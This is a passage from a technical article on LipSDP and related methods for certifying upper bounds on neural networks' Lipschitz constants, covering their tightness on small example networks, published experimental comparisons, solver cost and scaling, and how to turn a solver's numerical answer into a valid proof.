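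The true constant never exceeds $K$, because the difference between two outputs is always $W_\ell D_\ell\cdots D_1W_0(x-y)$ for some chord slopes. LipSDP never returns less than $K$, because every choice of slopes in the interval satisfies the neurons' quadratic constraints. Hence

$$\text{true constant}\ \le\ K\ \le\ \text{LipSDP-Neuron}.$$

No sound method that ignores the biases can return less than $K$ either. For ReLU, take a pattern of slopes, each 0 or 1, that attains $K$. With one hidden layer, the neurons' inputs at $x=0$ are the biases, so a bias of 1 makes a neuron active and a bias of $-1$ makes it inactive. In a deeper network, the first layer's outputs at $x=0$ are then fixed, so we can choose the second layer's biases to put its neurons in the desired states, and continue this way through the later layers. No neuron changes state near $x=0$, so the network is affine there with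 the chosen slopes, and its Lipschitz constant is $K$. For tanh, a neuron input of 0 gives slope 1 and a very large one gives a slope near 0, so suitable biases bring the constant as close to $K$ as we like.

The gap between $K$ and the true constant can be as large as the weights permit. The opposing-pair network has $K=1$, but its true constant is 0 if the two biases are equal. Summing $d$ such pairs gives $K=d$, but the true constant is still 0. Kuang and colleagues prove that such examples exist for ReLU and tanh, and conclude that a method based only on differences can be infinitely loose.

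### The identity network

A network with two ReLU neurons and no biases shows the same effect in a function whose Lipschitz constant needs no calculation. Let

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x .$$

This network, which we call the identity network, has Lipschitz constant 1. With slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$, its gain is $s_1+s_2$, so the worst-pattern constant is 2. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is also 2. LipSDP-Neuron must therefore also return 2.

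The matrix inequality confirms this. With $T=tI$, the quadratic form of $M(\rho,T)$ at an input change $a$ and output changes $u$ and $v$ of the two neurons is

$$-\rho a^2+2t\,a(u-v)-(t-1)(u-v)^2-t(u+v)^2 .$$

It is nonpositive everywhere exactly when $t>1$ and $\rho\ge t^2/(t-1)$. The smallest possible $\rho$ is 4, at $t=2$.

LipSDP has to allow for both neurons being active at once, which never happens in this network because their inputs are opposite numbers. The semidefinite program doesn't depend on the biases, so it would be the same if both biases were 1. The network would then compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $2x$ between $-1$ and 1, so the bound of 2 would be exact.

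The naive lower bound $\|W_\ell\cdots W_0\|$ is also 2 for the identity network, twice the true constant. This norm is the gain when every slope is 1, so it is a lower bound on $K$. It is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the network's own constant only if some input activates every ReLU neuron.

The discrepancy grows with depth. If we chain $\ell$ identity networks and merge the adjacent weight matrices, the result still computes $f(x)=x$, so its true constant is 1. But setting all slopes to 1 gives a gain of $2^\ell$, which is also the product bound. With ten hidden layers, the naive lower bound, the worst-pattern constant, LipSDP-Neuron and the product bound all equal 1,024.

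### What the S-procedure adds

For the identity network, the whole error comes from the missing biases. They cause none of the error for $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1^\top x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2^\top x)$, a pair of ReLU neurons whose weight vectors meet at 60 degrees. All four activation patterns are reachable, so the true constant and $K$ are both 1, but LipSDP-Neuron returns 1.061.

LipSDP's bound can exceed the true constant because its matrix inequality also holds for sums. If $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$, we can evaluate its quadratic form at several changes and add the results. The inequality then limits the total squared output change even if each neuron's constraint holds only in total over these changes. LipSDP-Layer also lets slack at one neuron offset a violation at another. LipSDP-Neuron rules that out, but it still lets a neuron's slack under one input change offset its own violation under another.

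Two input changes are enough to produce the excess. Let $p_1=(0.866,\,0.5)$ and $p_2=(0.866,\,-0.5)$.

| Input change | Changes in neuron inputs | Changes in neuron outputs | $\Delta w(\Delta v-\Delta w)$ for each neuron | Change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.866, 0.866 | 0.433, 0.433 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.75, −0.75 | −0.1875 | 1.5 |

The second row implies a slope of 1.5, which no ReLU neuron has. For each neuron, though, the slack in the first row exactly offsets this violation. The total squared output change is 2.25 and the total squared input change is 2, so $\rho$ cannot be smaller than $2.25/2=9/8$. By semidefinite programming duality, the best such collection of changes always gives exactly the LipSDP-Neuron value.

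This description also limits how much the S-procedure can lose. Grothendieck's inequality and its relatives, which come from functional analysis, restrict how much the maximum of an expression can grow when vectors replace numbers. Wang, Prakriya and Jha applied this kind of inequality to Lipschitz bounds in *A quantitative geometric approach to neural-network smoothness* (2022). For one hidden layer, slopes in $[0,1]$ and a single output, a short argument gives

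$$\text{LipSDP-Neuron}\ \le\ \sqrt{\pi/2}\;K\ \approx\ 1.253\,K .$$

Take the best collection of changes $a_1,\dots,a_m$, scaled so that their squared lengths add up to 1. Let the vector $V_i$ list the changes in neuron $i$'s input across the collection, and let $U_i$ list the changes in its output. The neuron's constraint is $U_i^\top(V_i-U_i)\ge0$, which means that $U_i=\tfrac12(V_i+r_i)$ for some vector $r_i$ no longer than $V_i$. If $c_i$ are the output weights, the LipSDP-Neuron value is the length of $\sum_ic_iU_i$, so

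$$\text{LipSDP-Neuron}\ \le\ \tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl\|\textstyle\sum_ic_iV_i\bigr\|+\sum_i|c_i|\,\|V_i\|\Bigr).$$

Now mix the collection into one change $a=g_1a_1+\dots+g_ma_m$ with independent standard normal numbers $g_j$. Its expected length is at most 1. Neuron $i$'s input changes by $v_i=g^\top V_i$. For this single change, we can give slope 1 to the neurons whose contributions $c_iv_i$ are positive and slope 0 to the rest, or do the reverse. The better choice shows that

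$$K\,\|a\|\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl|\textstyle\sum_ic_iv_i\bigr|+\sum_i|c_iv_i|\Bigr).$$

The expected absolute value of $g^\top V$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|V\|$ for every vector $V$. Taking expectations on both sides therefore shows that $K$ is at least $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the LipSDP-Neuron value.

The factor cannot be improved, because some networks come arbitrarily close to it. For a sum of ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are spread evenly over the unit sphere, LipSDP-Neuron exceeds $K$ by 11% in two dimensions, and the ratio approaches 1.253 as the dimension grows. For several outputs, one can prove a weaker factor, $\pi/2\approx1.571$, by mixing the output directions with the same random numbers. With one input and one output, all $V_i$ are parallel and LipSDP-Neuron equals $K$, so the bound is exact on the opposing-pair and identity networks.

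For some networks, this guarantee also applies to the true constant. If a network has one hidden layer and the rows of $W_0$ are linearly independent, then $W_0x+b$ can be any vector, so every pattern is reachable whatever the biases are. The true constant then equals $K$, and LipSDP-Neuron overestimates it by at most 57%, or 25% with a single output. The rows can be linearly independent only if the network has at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, as in a classifier with 784 pixels and 50 hidden neurons. For that classifier, the guarantee is about the constant over all vectors of 784 numbers, most of which don't look like images.

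For deeper networks, the ratio of the bound to $K$ has no fixed limit. When two copies of the 60-degree pair with separate inputs feed their outputs into a third copy, $K$ is still 1, but LipSDP-Neuron returns $9/8$, the square of 1.061. Each further stage doubles the number of inputs and multiplies the bound by 1.061, so the bound exceeds $2K$ after twelve stages.

The small examples cover the different cases:

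| Network | True constant | Worst-pattern constant | LipSDP-Neuron | Product bound | Naive lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing-pair (tanh) | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Identity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60-degree pair | 1 | 1 | 1.061 | 1.732 | 1 |

### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with the product bound, the naive lower bound and two other methods, CPLip and SeqLip. They used networks with five hidden layers, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network classified more than 97% of the test images correctly.

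CPLip, by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet, treats each activation function as the average of the identity and a map that never increases distances. It expands the network into $2^\ell$ terms, bounds each one by a product of norms and averages them, which gives a guaranteed upper bound. For one hidden layer, the formula is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|W_1W_0\|+\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|\bigr),$$

the average of the naive lower bound and the product bound. For the diagonal network it gives 3, compared with 2 for LipSDP-Neuron and 2.5 for LipSDP-Layer.

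SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, uses singular value decompositions to split the problem into one maximisation over activation slopes per hidden layer, and multiplies the results. The exact maxima would give an upper bound, but they are hard to compute. SeqLip searches for them with a greedy algorithm that may stop below the maximum, so its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both. SeqLip may underestimate, but this does not weaken the result, because LipSDP-Neuron's value was still lower and was proven. In an appendix, Fazlyab and colleagues report a similar comparison for a small network trained on the Iris dataset of three flower species, bounding the outputs for all inputs within 0.01 of a given one. LipSDP's bound was close to the naive lower bound, while CPLip and the product bound were considerably looser.

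The paper states that the bounds on the MNIST networks almost equal the true Lipschitz constants, citing their closeness to the naive lower bound. Since $K$ lies between the naive lower bound and LipSDP-Neuron's bound, LipSDP-Neuron was close to $K$, and no other method that ignores the biases could have done much better. The true constant could still be much smaller. In a chain of five identity networks, LipSDP-Neuron and the naive lower bound both give exactly 32, but the true constant is 1. To support the claim, one would need an input at which the trained network's gradient is nearly as large as the bound, and the comparison includes no such measurement.

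Fazlyab and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer in the ordinary way and with two methods meant to make classifiers robust. PGD-Train uses images that an optimiser has altered to mislead the network. LP-Train minimises a provable limit on the worst-case error, computed with a linear program. Both methods produced networks with lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training did. When the researchers increased the size of the disturbances used in training, both accuracy and the bound fell.

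A network with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger Lipschitz constant, because the bound may be looser for one network than for another. One of these experiments used networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. If the LipSDP-Neuron bounds of two such networks differ by more than a factor of 1.571, the guarantee for one hidden layer implies that the network with the larger bound also has the larger true constant, as long as the rows of $W_0$ are linearly independent. A smaller difference does not show which constant is larger.

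Fazlyab and colleagues also found larger bounds for networks with leaky ReLU than for networks of the same shape with ReLU. The difference must come from the trained weights. With identical weights, the leaky ReLU bound would be no larger, because leaky ReLU has the narrower slope interval.

### Ratios for deeper and wider networks

In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani published LipSDP values for many random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. Each ratio below is one network's LipSDP-Neuron value divided by its product bound. A dash means the solver did not finish within 15 minutes.

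| Hidden layers | 20 neurons per layer | 40 neurons per layer | 100 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 49 | 0.38 | 0.53 | – |
| 74 | 0.26 | – | – |

LipSDP's advantage grows with depth and shrinks with width. The improvement per hidden layer is small, averaging about 2% at 20 neurons. Kuang and colleagues interpret the 2019 experiment with 100 hidden layers as showing that the product bound was more than $10^{20}$ times too large, or a factor of about 1.6 per hidden layer.

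The weights probably explain the difference. Xu and Sivaranjani describe them as normally distributed, but the published values fit positive weights much better. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer never exceeds the CPLip formula. Its pooled constraint requires the change in the hidden layer's output to be the average of $W_0\Delta_0$ and a vector whose norm is at most that of $W_0\Delta_0$, and the S-procedure is exact for a single constraint. The naive lower bound is therefore at least twice the LipSDP-Layer value minus the product bound. For the network with 100 neurons, that is $2\cdot0.965-1.046=0.884$. LipSDP-Neuron also returned 0.884, which the naive lower bound can't exceed, so the naive lower bound must equal the LipSDP-Neuron value. At the other four widths, the two agree to within 0.002.

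A naive lower bound of 0.884 is 85% of the product bound. Normal weights with mean zero would give at most about 20%, because a random direction in 100 dimensions lies mostly outside the four-dimensional space that $W_0$ can reach. Weights drawn uniformly between 0 and some positive number would give about 83%.

Positive weights also explain the pattern in the table. A matrix with random positive entries stretches a vector most when its entries are nearly equal, so consecutive layers are almost aligned. The misalignment lowers the ratio by a fraction of about $1/(3n)$ per additional layer, where $n$ is now the width. This predicts a ratio of 0.80 for 100 neurons and 19 hidden layers, and 0.25 for 20 neurons and 74 hidden layers, close to the measured 0.80 and 0.26. If the weights were positive, LipSDP-Neuron was exact on all these networks. The ratios then measure the error of the product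 bound but give little information about LipSDP on networks with mixed signs.

The same table lists CPLip as the most accurate method, but its values appear to be half of what they should be. For one hidden layer, the CPLip formula can't give less than half the product bound. With 20 neurons, the table lists 0.469, which is less than half the product bound of 1.020. Doubling the CPLip values gives almost exactly the LipSDP-Layer values. In their later paper, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani found CPLip looser than every variant of LipSDP. Wang, Prakriya and Jha's program, GeoLip, was about as accurate there as LipSDP-Layer.

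For normal weights with mean zero, we can calculate what to expect. With one very wide hidden layer, four inputs and one output, the bounds approach fixed fractions of the product bound:

| Quantity | Fraction of the product bound |
|---|---|
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.5 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.375 |
| Worst-pattern constant | $1/\pi\approx0.318$ |

LipSDP-Neuron is then only 18% above $K$, but $K$ is far above the true constant. Four inputs can produce at most about $n^4$ of the $2^n$ patterns, and if the biases are unrelated to the output weights, none of these patterns is likely to match the signs of those weights well. The true constant therefore grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, while $K$ grows like $n$. As the layer gets wider, the error from ignoring both the biases and the limit on patterns grows without bound, while the S-procedure's share stays below 26%.

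There are fewer measurements on trained networks. Kuang and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with three layers of width 100, for which the product bound is 26.78. ECLipsE, which chooses LipSDP's multipliers layer by layer, lowered this to 17.88, and the full LipSDP-Neuron bound can't be higher. Rescaling individual neurons can also lower the product bound without changing a ReLU network's function. They minimised the bound over all such rescalings and got 21.94, so rescaling alone gives more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. For networks trained with adaptive optimisers, they report that the rescaled product bound comes very close to the SDP bounds.

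Syed and Hu used explicit multipliers to compute several bounds for four other three-layer MNIST classifiers. The best bounds were 17.32, 19.04, 18.44 and 18.92 for widths of 100, 200, 300 and 400. LipSDP-Neuron can't exceed these either, so its bound hardly depends on width for these networks.

These figures don't measure how far the bounds lie above the true constants. Estimating that gap requires lower bounds computed from actual inputs. In the MaxMin experiments described earlier, the ratio of the SDP bound to the steepest sampled gradient rose from 1.08 with one hidden layer to 65 with 17. Sampling can miss the steepest point, especially in deep networks, so these ratios are upper limits on the overestimate. The experiments also used a different activation function, but they suggest that the bound deteriorates most as networks get deeper.

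### Proving that a bound is exact

The solver's output can sometimes show that LipSDP-Neuron equals $K$. Most solvers compute a solution to the dual problem along with the bound. This solution includes the best collection of changes, as a positive semidefinite matrix whose rank is the number of independent changes in the collection. If the rank is 1, a single change satisfies every neuron's constraint and reaches the bound. All its slopes then lie in the permitted interval, so the bound equals $K$. Whether the network can reach those slopes depends on the biases.

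When the problem includes the biases, the same rank test can show that the bound equals the true value. Ebihara and colleagues apply it to the largest output change within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one fixed input. Their constraints on single ReLU neurons ensure that a rank-one solution contains an actual input and the network's response to it, so the bound is exact and that input is a worst case.

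They tested this on an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Within that distance of the chosen image, only 26 neurons could change state, so they replaced the others with linear functions. The SDP gave a bound of 0.1416 on the output change, and its solution had rank 1. The image extracted from that solution lies exactly 0.1 from the original and changes the output by 0.1416, matching the bound. Changing the classifier's answer would require an output change of at least 0.1485, which is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt2$, so no disturbance of length 0.1 or less can change the answer for this image.

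Restricting the inputs to a small region also tightens ordinary Lipschitz bounds, because it narrows the neurons' slope intervals. Xu and Sivaranjani showed this on a 30-layer leaky ReLU network whose product bound was $3.07\times10^{10}$. As they shrank the region's radius from 5 to $1/3125$, the local bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the norm of the gradient at the centre. That norm is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant within the region, so the local bound was close to the true constant on the smallest regions.

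## What the semidefinite program costs to solve

LipSDP takes polynomial time, but with a standard solver it becomes impractical at a few thousand neurons. The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the matrix $M(\rho,T)$, which has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, and much less on the number of multipliers.

### What an interior-point solver does

Most LipSDP experiments use MOSEK, a commercial solver based on an interior-point method. Such a method replaces the constraint $M(\rho,T)\preceq0$ with a penalty and minimises

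$$\rho-\mu\,\log\det\bigl(-M(\rho,T)\bigr)$$

for some positive number $\mu$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the penalty grows without limit as any eigenvalue of $-M$ approaches zero. This keeps the search inside the permitted region. The solver then lowers $\mu$ in stages, and the minimum moves towards the edge of the region, where the best $\rho$ lies.

The network with one neuron and both weights equal to 1 shows the effect. Here $\det(-M)=\rho(2\lambda-1)-\lambda^2$, and setting both derivatives to zero gives

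$$\lambda=\rho=\tfrac12\bigl(1+2\mu+\sqrt{1+4\mu^2}\bigr).$$

For $\mu=1$, $0.1$, $0.01$ and $0.001$, $\rho$ is about 2.618, 1.110, 1.010 and 1.001, and the exact optimum is 1.

At each stage the solver takes one or more Newton steps, which approximate the penalised function by a quadratic and move towards that quadratic's minimum. Let $F=-M$ have size $N\times N$, let $p$ be the number of unknowns, and let $F_i$ be the derivative of $F$ with respect to unknown $i$. A step has three parts:

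1. Invert $F$, which takes on the order of $N^3$ operations.
2. Compute $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}F_iF^{-1}F_j)$ for every pair of unknowns. These numbers form the $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives.
3. Solve a system of $p$ linear equations, which takes on the order of $p^3$ operations.

A few dozen steps are usually enough, almost regardless of the problem's size. MOSEK also updates a dual solution at each step, which adds work of the same order.

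The number of operations in the second part depends on how the solver handles the matrices $F_i$. If it treats them as full matrices, each needs $N^3$ operations. LipSDP-Neuron has about as many unknowns as neurons, so the total grows like the fourth power of the number of neurons. This agrees with the order $\ell^4m^4$ that Xu and Sivaranjani give for $\ell$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons. But one neuron's multiplier affects $F$ only through a matrix of rank 2. A solver that uses this can compute all the traces from a few matrix products, and the total then grows like the cube of the number of neurons.

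With LipSDP-Layer's $\ell+1$ unknowns, the second part takes less time and the third takes almost none. The solver still has to invert the same $N\times N$ matrix at every step, so sharing multipliers cannot remove the cubic growth.

The solver stores several $N \times N$ matrices, so memory grows like $N^2$. At eight bytes per number, one matrix takes 72 megabytes for $N=3{,}000$ and 20 gigabytes for $N=50{,}000$.

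### The 2019 timings

Fazlyab and colleagues measured computation times on a 9-core CPU with 16 GB of memory. They used MOSEK through CVX, a MATLAB toolbox that translates optimisation problems into a solver's input format. The absolute times are now mainly of historical interest, but their growth is still informative. For one hidden layer, they were:

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron (s) | LipSDP-Layer (s) |
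|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.91 | 17.88 |
| 1,500 | 82.12 | 58.61 |
| 2,000 | 200.88 | 146.09 |
| 2,500 | 376.07 | 245.94 |
| 3,000 | 734.63 | 473.25 |

Doubling the network from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplies the solve time by 8.9 for LipSDP-Neuron and 8.1 for LipSDP-Layer, close to the factor of 8 that cubic growth would give. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer takes only 36% less time than LipSDP-Neuron, even though it has 2 unknowns instead of 3,001.

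A second experiment used deeper networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Total neurons | LipSDP-Neuron (s) | LipSDP-Layer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 20.33 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 32.18 | 7.06 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 87.45 | 25.88 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 135.85 | 40.39 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 221.2 | 64.90 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 707.56 | 216.49 |

Fazlyab and colleagues split these networks into five-layer blocks, so the 12 minutes for 50,000 neurons in the last row was spent on separate SDPs of at most about 500 neurons each. Splitting makes the time grow roughly in proportion to depth, but it also loosens the bound. If the cubic growth of the first experiment continued, one SDP with 50,000 neurons would take about 39 days, and a single matrix of that size would not fit into the computer's memory.

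LipSDP-Layer saved more time here, cutting the solve time by a factor of 3 to 6. Having fewer unknowns reduces the solve time, but by a much smaller factor than the drop in unknowns from 501 to 6 per block.

Xu and Sivaranjani later ran both variants without splitting, using networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute time limit. LipSDP-Neuron failed at about 2,300 neurons and LipSDP-Layer at about 3,900.

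### Chordal decomposition

Xue and colleagues use the block-tridiagonal form of $M$, an example of chordal sparsity, to split the large constraint into small ones. For two hidden layers the split is

$$\begin{pmatrix}A&B&0\\B^\top&C&D\\0&D^\top&E\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A&B&0\\B^\top&C_1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&C_2&D\\0&D^\top&E\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_1+C_2=C .$$

If both matrices on the right are negative semidefinite, so is their sum. Conversely, if the matrix on the left is negative semidefinite and $A\prec0$, then choosing $C_1=B^\top A^{-1}B$ makes both matrices on the right negative semidefinite, by the Schur complement rule. The split therefore doesn't change the optimum.

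The largest network Xue and colleagues tested had two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. Their method replaces this network's single constraint of size 2,452 with 49 constraints of size 100 or less. It was clearly faster than LipSDP on networks deeper than about 20 layers.

Chordal decomposition helps much less when layers are wide. Each cut adds a full symmetric matrix $C_1$ that the solver has to find, which means 1,275 more unknowns for layers of 50 neurons and about 500,000 more for layers of 1,000. The decomposition doesn't help with a network that has only one hidden layer, because there is nothing to split.

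### An eigenvalue problem for first-order methods

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, remove the matrix constraint altogether. For a network with one output, they start from an equivalent SDP that minimises a number $\zeta$, which is twice the Lipschitz bound, subject to $C\preceq0$, where $C$ is an enlarged version of $M$. They then add redundant variables that leave the optimum unchanged but make violations easy to repair. If the largest eigenvalue of $C$ is $\alpha>0$, shifting these variables and raising $\zeta$ by $\kappa\alpha$ lowers every eigenvalue by $\alpha$. For one hidden layer, $\kappa=2+\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$, where $w_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$. Every violation thus has a known price, and adding that price to the objective gives

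$$\text{minimise}\quad\zeta+\kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\lambda_{\max}(C)\bigr),$$

where the only remaining constraints are that the variables be nonnegative. This problem, EP-LipSDP (EP stands for exact penalty), has the same optimum as LipSDP. First-order methods, which use only gradients, can solve it. Each step needs the largest eigenvalue of $C$ and its eigenvector, and the Lanczos algorithm approximates both by multiplying $C$ by a series of vectors. No step has to invert $C$.

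The program LipDiff runs on graphics processors. For a convolutional image classifier with a 22,529 by 22,529 matrix, it lowered the bound from 35.45, the product bound, to 14.82 in 46 minutes. On the same server, the interior-point solver MOSEK ran out of memory on another network's matrix of size 4,021, despite having 528 GB. One such matrix takes only about 130 MB, and in 2019 MOSEK had handled 3,000 neurons with 16 GB, so the failure probably came from how the software set up the problem, not from a basic limit of interior-point methods.

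In practice, LipDiff can stop well short of the optimum. For the network with the matrix of size 4,021, it returned 14.76 with approximate eigenvalues and 13.08 with exact ones, so the first bound was at least 13% too high. The result also depends on the starting point. Wang, Hu and colleagues start from multipliers that certify the product bound, which was 24.79 for this network. From a random start, the bound fell only to 2,202.

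Xu and Sivaranjani report even worse bounds from LipDiff, up to a million times the product bound on random networks with 50 layers. This contradicts the claim by Wang, Hu and colleagues that LipDiff's bound is never worse than the product bound, possibly because their published algorithm returns the last value it computes. Returning the best value found, including the one at the recommended starting point, would guarantee the claim.

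### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, uses the block structure to eliminate one layer after another. In the form of the inequality with unknowns $\Lambda_k$ and $\gamma$, define

$$S_0=I,\qquad S_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W_{k-1}^\top\Lambda_k\quad\text{for }k=1,\dots,\ell .$$

If $S_1,\dots,S_\ell$ are all positive definite, the smallest $\gamma$ that these multipliers certify is $\|W_\ell S_\ell^{-1}W_\ell^\top\|$, and the Lipschitz bound is its square root. This restates LipSDP without approximation. ECLipsE introduces the approximation by choosing $\Lambda_1$ first, then $\Lambda_2$, and so on. For each choice, it solves a small SDP that minimises $\|W_kS_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|$, the squared Lipschitz bound from the network's input to the inputs of the next layer. The best choice for the next layer may not be best for the final output, so ECLipsE can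 miss the LipSDP optimum. With one hidden layer, however, the next layer is the output, so ECLipsE solves the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron.

For $\ell$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, the cost falls from the order of $\ell^4m^4$ to $\ell m^4$, so it grows only linearly with depth. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small SDP with the formula

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\|W_{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W_{k-1}^\top\|}\,I ,$$

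which lowers the cost to $\ell m^3$. It took 15.63 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, whereas ECLipsE exceeded the limit of 30 minutes at a width of 300.

### Closed-form multipliers

Syed and Hu found further formulas of this kind. Write $\Gamma_k=W_{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W_{k-1}^\top$. For positive multipliers, the condition $S_k\succ0$ is the same as

$$\Lambda_k^{-1}\succ\tfrac12\Gamma_k ,$$

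so any diagonal matrix that exceeds $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ in this sense gives a sound bound. One of their formulas uses Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. It is therefore enough to make the inverse of each neuron's multiplier larger than half the sum of the absolute values in its row of $\Gamma_k$. This gives every neuron its own multiplier and needs no spectral norm until the last step.

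On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the row-sum formula gave a bound of 67.64, compared with 74.57 for ECLipsE-Fast. A rescaled version gave 91.33, but it was tighter than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four trained digit classifiers. Since no formula is always best and all take little compute, Syed and Hu suggest computing several bounds and keeping the smallest.

### Convolutional layers

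A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at every position of an image. LipSDP can treat it as an ordinary layer with a very large weight matrix, but the SDP then grows with the number of pixels. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) instead describes the layer as a dynamical system that moves across the image in two directions and stores the nearby values it still needs. The system's matrices depend on the kernel and the number of channels (values per pixel), but not on the size of the image. For a 3-by-3 kernel with 16 input and 16 output channels, the system has 64 stored values and 16 inputs, so an 80-by-80 matrix describes the layer. The ordinary weight matrix for a 32-by-32-pixel image would have 16,384 rows.

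The same method also handles the network one layer at a time. It assigns each layer a quadratic function of the difference between two signals, and requires that the function's value not increase from one layer to the next. Each requirement is a separate matrix inequality, but a single SDP can choose all the functions. For some types of layer, Pauli and colleagues restrict the quadratic functions to keep the problem manageable, so the bound can be looser than the full SDP's.

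| Method | Keeps the LipSDP-Neuron optimum? | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Chordal decomposition | Yes | One SDP with many small constraints |
| EP-LipSDP | Yes, if it converges | Largest eigenvalue at every step |
| ECLipsE | Guaranteed only for one hidden layer | One small SDP per layer |
| ECLipsE-Fast and other closed-form methods | No | Matrix products and norms |
| Convolutions as dynamical systems | Not in general | One SDP with small constraints for each layer |

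### The largest networks as of 2026

The size of the largest full SDP that a standard solver can handle has hardly changed since 2019. In their 2026 study of feedback systems, Wang and colleagues used CVX and MOSEK on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Their full SDP combines LipSDP's constraints with a model of the machine that the network controls. They solved it for 60 layers of 50 neurons, or 3,000 neurons in total, but ran out of memory at 80 layers. A version with chordal decomposition also failed at 80 layers, while EP-LipSDP still worked at 100.

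The largest network in that study had 5,000 layers of 50 neurons each, or 250,000 in total. EP-LipSDP ran out of memory on it and ECLipsE took more than an hour, so only the closed-form methods finished.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also used LipDiff to get a bound for AlexNet 73% below the product bound, but they split the network to do so. The largest matrix in any problem they solved without splitting had size 22,529.

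### From a solver's answer to a proof

A numerical solver satisfies the matrix inequality only up to a tolerance, which Xue and colleagues set to $10^{-6}$. The largest eigenvalue of $M(\rho,T)$ may therefore be slightly positive, and the returned $\rho$ may be slightly below the optimum. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran two solvers on the same SDP, for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. MOSEK gave a bound of 7.43, and SCS, a first-order solver, gave 7.38. The SDP has only one optimal value, so at least one of these results is inaccurate. If the optimum is close to 7.43, the 7.38 bound has no valid certificate, even if it exceeds the true Lipschitz constant.

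For one hidden layer and slopes in $[0,1]$, a small violation is easy to account for. Suppose $T$ is diagonal with nonnegative entries and the largest eigenvalue of $M(\rho,T)$ is $\varepsilon>0$. The proof of the theorem then gives

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\le\rho\,\|\Delta_0\|^2+\varepsilon\bigl(\|\Delta_0\|^2+\|\Delta_1\|^2\bigr).$$

The change $\Delta_1$ in the hidden layer's output is at most $\|W_0\|$ times as long as $\Delta_0$, so $\rho+\varepsilon(1+\|W_0\|^2)$ is a safe replacement for $\rho$. With more layers, the correction also includes the squared products of the weight matrices' norms. For ten hidden layers whose weight matrices have norm 3, a violation of $10^{-6}$ adds more than 3,000 to $\rho$.

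Recomputing $\rho$ from the returned multipliers avoids this correction. Discard the solver's $\rho$ and keep only $T$. If $2T-W_1^\top W_1$ is positive definite, the Schur complement rule shows that the smallest $\rho$ this $T$ certifies is

$$\rho(T)=\lambda_{\max}\Bigl(W_0^\top T\,(2T-W_1^\top W_1)^{-1}\,TW_0\Bigr).$$

For slopes in $[\alpha,\beta]$, the matrix inside the brackets becomes $(\alpha+\beta)^2$ times the original minus $2\alpha\beta\,W_0^\top TW_0$. Using the formula requires first setting all off-diagonal and negative diagonal entries of $T$ to zero. If $2T-W_1^\top W_1$ is then not positive definite, adding a small positive number to every diagonal entry of $T$, repeatedly if needed, makes it positive definite.

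In the diagonal network, the exact solution is $T=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ with $\rho=4$. Suppose a solver returns $T=\mathrm{diag}(1.001,\,3.998)$ and $\rho=3.9999$. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is then about 0.00005, small enough to pass a loose tolerance, but the resulting bound of 1.999975 is below the true Lipschitz constant of 2. Recomputing $\rho$ from the returned $T$ with the formula gives $\rho(T)\approx4.000004$ and a valid bound of 2.000001. This bound is only about a millionth too large, even though the multipliers are off by about a thousandth, because $\rho(T)$ changes very little near the best $T$.

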